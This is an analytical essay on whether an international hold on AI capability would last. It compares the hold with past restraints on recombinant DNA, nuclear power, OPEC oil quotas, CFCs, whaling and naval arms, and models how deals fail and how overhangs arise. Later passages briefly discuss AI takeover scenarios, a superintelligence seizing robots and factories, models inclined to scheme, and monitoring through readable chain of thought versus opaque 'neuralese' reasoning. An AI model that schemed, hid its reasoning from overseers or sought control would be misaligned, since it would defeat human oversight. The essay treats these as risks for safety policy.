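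AI companies ignored a similar letter in 2023, but Berg's letter came from people who did the experiments themselves. It also came when the technique was only a few years old, Grace notes in a study of the episode, so no company yet depended on it.

The pause didn't stop people preparing to profit once it ended. In November 1974, Stanford University applied for a patent on gene cloning on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter. The patent later earned about $255 million in licence fees. AI companies could prepare similarly during a hold by buying chips and collecting untested ideas.

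In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules the next year. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing. Others needed bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its funding. It later restricted the grants of Martin Cline, a doctor who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980.

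Compliance with the NIH rules got worse once laboratories had something valuable to compete for. By 1977 several were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that the laboratory kept working with the results after it discovered the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, avoided the rules legally. They mainly covered natural genes from animals and viruses, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene and had bacteria making insulin by 1978.

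The NIH began relaxing its rules late that year, as evidence grew that the danger was small. Commercial interest was also growing, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Yi attributes the change partly to commercial interests. In his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters gives more weight to the evidence. He estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most.

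Relaxing the rules was right in this case because the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. A limit on AI capability would face the same commercial pressure even if the next step remained just as dangerous. Governments would also lack the NIH's main tool, control over research funding, because private investors pay for most frontier AI research.

### How did fear beat a valuable technology?

Germany's 17 nuclear reactors were producing more than a fifth of its electricity when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The accident harmed nobody in Germany, but within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never reopened, and by the summer parliament had voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

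Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha's "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" (2022) estimates that the closures cost society €3–8 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of early deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. For all the countries that have limited nuclear power, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates a loss of $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mentions tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases. Even the lower figures show that a rich democracy will give up a very useful technology if it is frightened enough.

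The benefits of nuclear power were easy for Germany to give up because few people noticed them. Households got the same electricity from coal as from uranium, and nobody could say which deaths a reactor would have prevented. The reactors' owners did notice, and sued the government, eventually settling for about €2.4 billion in compensation. Holding AI at near-human capability would take away future improvements, which are similarly hard to see, but any company that wanted to sell them could tell people about them.

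A vivid accident can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and AI Impacts thinks such "warning shots" may help keep a restraint in place as well as start it. The AI break-ins of 2026 have so far produced no images that people are likely to remember in 2040. Regulators also have reason to stay cautious because, as AI Impacts points out, they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

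Fear of nuclear power did fade when energy became scarce. After Russia cut its gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the German government kept the last three reactors running three and a half months longer than planned. By April 2023, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the nuclear exit was wrong. The reactors closed that month anyway, partly because their owners had spent years preparing to shut them and didn't want to keep running them. An AI company could resume training within days of a hold ending, so this kind of inertia wouldn't keep a hold in place once the public changed its mind.

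Other countries have gone further in reversing course. More than 20 governments pledged in December 2023 to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium repealed its own nuclear exit law in 2025. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Higher demand for power did eventually weaken the restraint, but only 45 years after the accident.

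It took so long partly because limits on building reactors also stopped them getting cheaper. According to AI Impacts, the cost fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when regulation and protest began to slow construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, and reactors stayed too expensive to be very tempting. A capability hold would have the opposite effect, because firms would keep using AI and finding new ways to profit from it.

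### When do oil producers cheat?

OPEC's members agree to pump less oil than they could so that the price stays high. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $10 to produce. A small member that pumps one more barrel than its quota allows gains almost $60, because its extra barrel hardly changes the world price. The more closely the other members keep to their quotas, the higher the price and the more a member can earn by cheating.

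Cheating on OPEC quotas has been common, though usually modest. Dibooglu and AlGudhea, in *ALL TIME CHEATERS VERSUS CHEATERS IN DISTRESS*, compared monthly output with quotas from 1986 to 2004. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quota by 3.4% on average. The United Arab Emirates exceeded its quota the most, by 17.6%, while Indonesia produced 1.7% less than its quota.

Dibooglu and AlGudhea found that most OPEC members overproduced after a large fall in the oil price and underproduced after a large rise. If cheating simply followed the reward, they would have done the opposite. (After price changes of ordinary size, most of them ended up overproducing either way.) Their explanation is that governments pay for public services with oil money, so they pump more when each barrel brings in less. A simpler reason may also be that members already pumping as fast as they can in a boom have no spare capacity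 to cheat with.

A government in a capability hold might therefore be most tempted to break it during a slump, when permit revenue has fallen and the government can no longer afford the citizens' dividend. This fits Jones's argument that people gamble less as they get richer, but it is a problem for Plan A, because its governments would get most of their income from AI and any fall in that income would hurt them badly.

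Kazakhstan shows what happens when the reward for extra output does rise. In January 2025, a group led by the American oil company Chevron opened a $48 billion expansion of the country's Tengiz field. Kazakhstan was soon producing far more than its quota, and its energy minister said national interests would come before those of OPEC+, the wider group that includes Kazakhstan and Russia. The government would have found it hard to tell foreign investors to leave their new wells idle. A government in a near-human hold would have similar trouble with the owners of half-used data centres.

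OPEC+ countries that overproduce must promise to produce less later. In January 2026, Kazakhstan, Iraq, the Emirates and Oman pledged to triple these make-up cuts to 829,000 barrels a day by June (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). Kazakhstan's share was 669,000 barrels a day, about 43% of its quota of 1.569 million early that year (Rigzone, 2026, *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries*). In June, the group extended the deadline for making up past overproduction to the end of December (Kazakov, 2026, *Страны ОПЕК+ будут компенсировать сверхдобычу нефти до конца 2026 года*).

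Saudi Arabia has sometimes punished cheating. By the summer of 1985, it had cut its own output to about a quarter of its 1980 level while others cheated. It then raised production sharply, and within a year the price had fallen by more than half. Dibooglu and AlGudhea found the same pattern in data from later years, with Saudi Arabia ignoring ordinary cheating but retaliating when there was a lot of it. The Saudis could withstand the lower prices because their oil is cheap to produce and they won back customers. A country that carried out Plan A's threat would win back nothing, since it would lose its own data centres too.

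OPEC's quotas may have lasted so long because they restrict production so little. Jeff Colgan, in *Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), found no significant link between belonging to OPEC and producing less oil after controlling for other factors. He attributes this partly to cheating but mainly to quotas that were too easy to begin with. Nazer and Pescatori (2022) report in *OPEC and the Oil Market* that compliance has also varied a great deal over time. A limit on AI capability could weaken in the same way if every country stayed in the agreement but the ceiling was always set slightly above what the leading company had just built.

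Quotas also give members a reason to expand capacity, because those able to pump more can argue for a larger share. OPEC+ has been reviewing its members' capacity to help set future quotas. Talks with some members would continue until the end of March 2027, according to Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). Waters's *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* reports that the group has put off its decision until June 2027. If an AI treaty gave out permits according to installed computing power, countries would have the same reason to build data centres they didn't need.

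### Why did the CFC ban get stricter?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on CFCs, at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main gases by about the end of the century. By 1992 its members had decided that rich countries would stop making them by 1996, and poorer countries followed in 2010. The cost of keeping the deal fell over time because chemists kept finding replacements. Most fears that a deal will weaken are based on the opposite assumption, that the cost of keeping it rises each year.

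DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. It opposed strict limits for years but came to support an international agreement in 1986, when it could expect to gain from a ban by selling the replacements at a higher price. In contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI, and neither has another product to sell if governments stop the next model.

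The substitute would have to be AI that people are still allowed to use. This favours holding AI near human level, because AI at that level could do far more of what people want from superintelligence than today's models can. Carlsmith discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build specialised "tool AI" instead of systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. He thinks such tools could provide many of the same benefits, but expects people to give up more than Aguirre hopes. No such tool, however, would substitute for a lasting military lead.

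Violations of the Montreal Protocol were also unusually easy to detect, because CFCs mix into the air and scientists can measure the world's emissions without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This kind of monitoring would not detect a secret AI training run, which releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could sample.

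### One industry, before and after it lost its value

Governments largely failed to limit whaling while it was still a large industry. The International Whaling Commission set catch limits from the late 1940s, but they were far too high, and the Soviet Union secretly exceeded even those. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in "Too Much Is Never Enough" (2014) that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported.

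By 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, whales were scarce and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. Most member countries no longer hunted whales, so they gave up no income by voting for a ban. The moratorium took effect in 1986 and remains in force. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and Japan left the commission in 2019, but catches are a tiny fraction of what they were in the 1960s.

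This is some of the best historical evidence for an early cap, because the industry and the commission stayed the same while the value changed. But the evidence is imperfect because Western opinion also turned strongly against whaling in the 1970s, and the low value in 1982 was partly a result of the earlier failure, since fleets had killed most of the whales.

The moratorium was also meant to be temporary. The commission promised to review it by 1990, and in 1994 it accepted, in principle, a method its scientists had devised for setting safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow commercial hunting. Some members had wanted to give whales time to recover, but others thought it wrong to kill them at all and had no reason to end the ban when numbers rose. A coalition for an AI hold could divide in the same way between people who want to wait until superintelligence is safe and people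 who never want it built. Carlsmith warns that extremely high standards for lifting a restraint, such as a formal proof of safety, can be a mistake because waiting has its own risks. Japan and Norway could argue that such standards also drive members out.

The bans on human cloning and germline editing have also lasted well, but mostly without a serious test. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But few parents need these techniques, because doctors can already screen embryos for most serious inherited diseases. Many more parents would want editing if it could safely make a child healthier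 or cleverer than average. Some investors think it might, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

### Has anyone kept a technology but forbidden improvements?

None of the six restraints closely matches a capability hold. The rules on germline editing are roughly the opposite, since many countries let scientists improve the technique in the laboratory but not use it to make a baby.

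In 2002 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new nuclear power stations but let each existing one produce a fixed further amount of electricity, enough for a working life of about 32 years. The utilities kept their income from the reactors and continued to lobby. In 2010 a new government under Merkel gave the reactors an average of 12 more years. It reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident. Without the accident, the law would have been a fairly clear example of a restraint that the companies still profiting under it weakened after a change of government.

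The naval treaties between the world wars are a better match, and they involved rival powers. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to keep an allotted number of battleships, build almost no new ones for ten years, and make none larger than 35,000 tons. Compliance was easier to check than it would be for AI, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The limits mostly held for over a decade and saved all five countries a great deal of money. But their navies turned to cruisers, which the treaty allowed in any number, and to aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the next war. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

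Developers under a capability hold could shift their effort to work it doesn't restrict, as navies did when they built cruisers. For example, they could build better tools for existing models or use ever larger teams of agents. A rule that measured only the training of new models would not cover either.

None of the other technologies in these cases, however, could do the research needed to improve itself. When Japan left the naval treaty, its rivals had years to respond. If a country left a hold that kept AI near human level, its rivals might have only weeks. AI Impacts adds that the harm from earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Germany could get most of what it wanted by closing its own reactors, even while France kept running more than 50, but a hold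 on AI would achieve very little if America kept it and China ignored it.

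## If a hold breaks down, which level leaves the world better placed?

A hold on AI might end less gently than the naval treaties did. The world would have had extra years for safety research, but AI might then advance far faster than it would have without a hold. The level of the cap affects how much research gets done in those years and how fast AI advances afterwards.

### How likely is a deal to fail?

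Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, made the earlier estimate that an international deal has a 35–40% chance of declining within five years. He attributes about half the risk to the deal dissolving and half to it staying in force but losing much of its effect. The figure is his judgement, with a wide margin of error, and he discusses it further in AI 2040's supplement on deal decline.

If the risk of failure were constant, it would be about 8–10% a year, or 58–64% over ten years, and half of all such deals would fail within seven or eight years. Plan A's hold begins only after about five years of scaling, so the deal would have a 60–65% chance of lasting until the hold starts and a 36–42% chance of lasting until it ends.

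Past arms treaties have varied widely in how long they lasted. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*). New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the United States and Russia might now deploy more strategic weapons for the first time in over 35 years.

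Other treaties stop working while still formally in force. In 2008 Russia began testing a cruise missile that broke a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*. American officials complained in private, didn't accuse Russia publicly until July 2014, and did little more for several years. This kind of failure may be worse for honest members than an open collapse, because they keep holding back while the cheater moves ahead. Six years of cheating could defeat an AI hold at any level, but a country that already had near-human AI would need far less time to do it.

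The nuclear treaties probably make an AI hold look more durable than it would be. Missiles are expensive to build and maintain, so a government saves money by agreeing to have fewer, but it would give up income under an AI hold.

A supporter of Plan A whose group has run several war games about this kind of deal reports that the deal often breaks down, although governments could take steps to make leaving harder. The supporter didn't say how many games had ended this way. Players who leave a deal in a game also lose no income and face no voters, so their behaviour is only a rough guide. Still, players in Kokotajlo's war games did agree to unplug their data centres, so frightened governments may find it easier to begin a hold than to maintain it.

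### Would better AI hold the deal together?

Lifland's guess that Plan S is more likely to fail than Plan A depends on better AI helping governments develop technology that stabilises the deal. AI 2040 gives the example of a reliable lie detector for people. Officials could use it to prove that they weren't cheating, and anyone who refused the test would need a good reason. A sympathetic reviewer of the plan puts the chance that lie detection arrives in time at about 70%.

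But this technology might arrive after the most dangerous years. In AI 2040, lie detectors that work on AIs become reliable only in 2037. If detectors for people also took until 2037, about half of the deals made in 2030 would have failed by then at Lifland's rate.

Lifland isn't confident in this guess. He thinks scaling at nearly full speed would do more damage to a deal than Plan A's slower pace, even before AI reached the level of top experts. He says if the risk of failure were very low, he would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer Plan S. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

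Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, quotes the scenario's firmer statement that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. But at Lifland's rate, a typical deal of any kind would fail within a decade, so the same would be nearly as true of Plan A.

Critics who prefer to stop early accept that deals break down, but don't see how moving closer to dangerous AI would help. One thinks stopping later might weaken the deal, because countries would already have passed the most obvious place to stop. This critic also doubts that dozens of companies would all apply the best available safety methods, year after year, to AI that can outperform top experts. A single serious lapse could end the deal or cause much greater harm.

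Nobody has observed a country with near-human AI, so Lifland's guess about stabilising technology and the critics' guess about temptation both rest mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

### What would the world have gained by then?

Lifland's main reason for preferring Plan A is that it would leave the world better placed than Plan S even if both lasted equally long. If Plan S dissolved after three years, the world would be safer than if it had raced, because it would have gained time. Plan A would have gained the same time, and people would also have used better AI for alignment research and for help with decisions. Researchers would also have been able to study systems closer to the ones that could take control.

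According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimates that Plan A would provide a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in a race at nearly full speed. Safety researchers would have computing power equivalent to 100 billion H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) running for a year, compared with half a million in the race. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, and they apply to a Plan A that is carried out in full.

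Most of that computing power would arrive late, because computing power grows about 10,000-fold over the decade in Plan A. If safety researchers received the same share of it each year, they would get about 0.4% of the ten-year total in the first three years and about 6% in the first five. A deal that dissolved after three years would therefore lose nearly all of the computing power planned for safety research. But 0.4% of 100 billion is still 400 million, or 800 times as much as in the race.

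However, more computing power might not improve safety much. The critic who doubts the companies also argues that today's AIs and their likely successors aren't good at the parts of alignment research that limit progress. If alignment needs a few new ideas that only exceptional people are likely to have, a million extra researcher-years of competent work could make little difference. An early cap would then give those people the same calendar time with less danger. Lifland's case is much stronger if alignment mostly needs a very large number of experiments.

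Some supporters of a long early halt would use the time to make people cleverer, which wouldn't require better AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them suggested doing this through genetic and other methods. A Plan A author replied that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that cleverer people might simply build superintelligence sooner. At the rate of breakdown Lifland expects, a deal would have only a 5–8% chance of lasting 30 years, so anyone relying on enhanced children to solve alignment needs a much more durable deal than he expects.

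### How fast would AI advance afterwards?

If a hold failed, AI might do most of the research needed to build its successors, and each generation could then build the next one faster. People often call this an intelligence explosion. Its speed would depend partly on the overhang left by the hold.

Forethought works out how large the overhang might become under Plan A. Computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030, making it about 100 times larger by 2033. Growth slows after 2034, but the total is still about 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would make it about 25 times faster (5²), and a 10,000-fold rise would make it roughly 600 times faster (5⁴).

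An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The result is very sensitive to the factor of five, which nobody has been able to measure:

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in computing power | A one-year explosion, if it began in 2033 | A one-year explosion, if it began in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
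| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project's estimate) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

Even the slowest case leaves governments much less time to react than they would have had without the deal. The overhang would also include methods that companies had published but regulators had forbidden anyone to use. A country that left the deal could use them all at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try, so persuading one leader to slow down might not be enough.

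A faster explosion does more harm if people would probably have survived a slower one. Forethought points out that if a race today were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly add to the danger. But if the risk today were 10%, partly because a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion, the overhang could make a fairly safe world very dangerous.

Plan A's authors disagree about this starting risk. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). An overhang that made a takeover certain after a breakdown would lower that chance by 10 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimate and by 55 on Greenblatt's. People who are more hopeful about avoiding a takeover in a race therefore have more reason to worry about the overhang.

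The sympathetic reviewer doubts that speed is the main danger. The reviewer thinks it matters more how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins, and they would know more after several years of a deal. The reviewer also argues that people and AIs could choose to go more slowly than the chips allowed. That argument is weaker after a breakdown, because countries that had just stopped trusting each other would be racing.

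An early cap can also produce an overhang. If companies kept buying chips to serve more customers and the world's stock of chips doubled each year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an explosion would then be about 11 times as fast. But the explosion couldn't begin until people had built AI that could do most of the research, so other countries would have more warning than under a near-human hold.

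Robots add to the difference. Someone discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a secret superintelligence in a world with few chips or robots would have to build an industrial base before it could defeat anyone, and other countries would probably notice. In Plan A's economy, the factories, robots and drone armies would already exist, and the superintelligence would only need to take control of them.

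### Should governments freeze chips instead?

Much of the overhang comes from letting the number of chips grow, which governments could limit separately from capability. Plan A restricts improvements in AI methods and relies mainly on more computing power to make AI more capable. Forethought instead proposes that governments ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then let AI become more capable slowly through better software. If this arrangement broke down, there would be much less unused computing power, so the explosion that followed should be slower, and countries would have less reason to fear a sudden breakout.

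This would seriously weaken safety. Today's models often work through a problem in written steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Companies with plenty of chips can make a model more capable by making it larger while keeping those steps readable. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Forethought replies that researchers will have to learn to align such models eventually, and could do so with help from less capable AI whose reasoning is still readable.

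Better software would also help secret projects, because people can copy a method much more easily than they can smuggle a data centre. Forethought suggests tighter security and methods that work only at very large scale or run badly on unofficial hardware. Nobody knows how well these measures would work.

The proposal also depends on governments controlling the pace of software progress, which may be very hard. One participant in the Plan A discussion imagined an American AI regulator with 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern about a data centre harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company makes its model slightly smarter, and rivals copy the method before the regulator understands it. By the time anyone notices that the new models are more inclined to scheme, the president is busy with a war. The participant guessed that such a system could slow software progress by at most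 a factor of two, and thought governments would be much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories. This objection to Plan A applies at least as strongly to a plan that makes software the main source of progress.

Forethought says it doesn't know which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because that would be easier to reverse. If neuralese proved too hard to trust, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take time. If Plan A's approach proved too dangerous, governments would have to destroy data centres and factories that were making people rich.

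A freeze on chips would also change the politics of a near-human hold. Voters who have supported limits on local data centres might like it, and governments could more easily threaten machines that supplied only a small part of the economy. But Plan A's enormous growth depends on building more chips and robots. Without them, the citizen's dividend would be much smaller, so people would have less to protect by keeping the hold.

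Some advocates of an early halt would go further and dismantle the chip industry. The participant who imagined the overstretched regulator proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The participant estimated that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train the most advanced AI again, and could revive the deal in the meantime. A milder version that restricted the chip supply but let software progress continue more slowly might gain 15 to 30 years.

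One of Plan A's authors thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. Under Plan A, the world would have billions of chips, so a hidden stock of 100,000 would matter little. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the owner of that stock might by 2040 have made AI methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be only a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. The proposal's supporter replied that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, and that other countries' spies would be more than 70% likely to discover the project. If both claims are right, this danger looks manageable, although one undetected project could still cause a catastrophe.

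Governments could also try to remove a country's chips when it leaves an agreement. *Article XV* of a draft treaty, published to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, would require a departing country to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, supervised by the treaty's international agency. This would prevent most of the hardware overhang if the country obeyed. But a country that left to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, so other members might have to take them by force. That would be easier under an early cap, when the country's economy depended less on the chips.

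### When is a shorter hold worth more?

A simple illustration can combine the risk of failure with the value of the work done beforehand. Suppose governments plan a ten-year hold, and a failed hold never restarts. If the yearly risk of failure is *r*, the number of full years they can expect is:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … + (1 − *r*)¹⁰

If an early cap has an 8.3% risk of breaking down each year, the lower end of the range that follows from Lifland's estimate, it would last 6.4 full years on average. If a near-human hold has a yearly risk of 20%, a figure invented to represent a much stronger temptation to leave, it would last 3.6 full years on average. To make up for the shorter hold, each year at near-human level would have to produce about 1.8 times as much useful safety work as a year under the early cap.

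That isn't a demanding requirement. If AI that matches top experts is any good at alignment research, millions of copies of it should easily double the amount of useful work. Changing the risks can also reverse the result:

| Yearly risk under an early cap | Yearly risk under a near-human hold | Expected full years (early cap, near-human hold) | How much a near-human year must be worth, in early-cap years |
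|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 20% | 6.4, 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.4, 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 12% | 8.3% | 5.3, 6.4 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes, as Lifland guesses, that an early cap is more likely to break down than a near-human hold. In that case, the near-human hold would leave the world better placed even if it produced a little less useful work each year.

The example so far treats every failure as harmless, which leaves out the overhang. With the first pair of risks, the early cap has a 58% chance of failing within the ten years, and the near-human hold has an 89% chance. If a failed early cap does as much harm as losing two early-cap years of safety work, and a failed near-human hold as much as losing five, each near-human year must now be worth about 2.7 early-cap years for the near-human hold to match the early cap. If a failed near-human hold did as much harm as losing 50 early-cap years,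 each near-human year would have to be worth nearly 14.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first months after a powerful system exists, which would help a near-human hold that didn't last long. But Plan A delivers most of its computing power late, so a hold that failed early would end before most of it arrived. The example also assumes that both holds start on the same day, but an early cap could begin as soon as governments signed a deal. At Lifland's rate, more than a third of deals like Plan A would fail before AI reached the level where the hold was supposed to begin.
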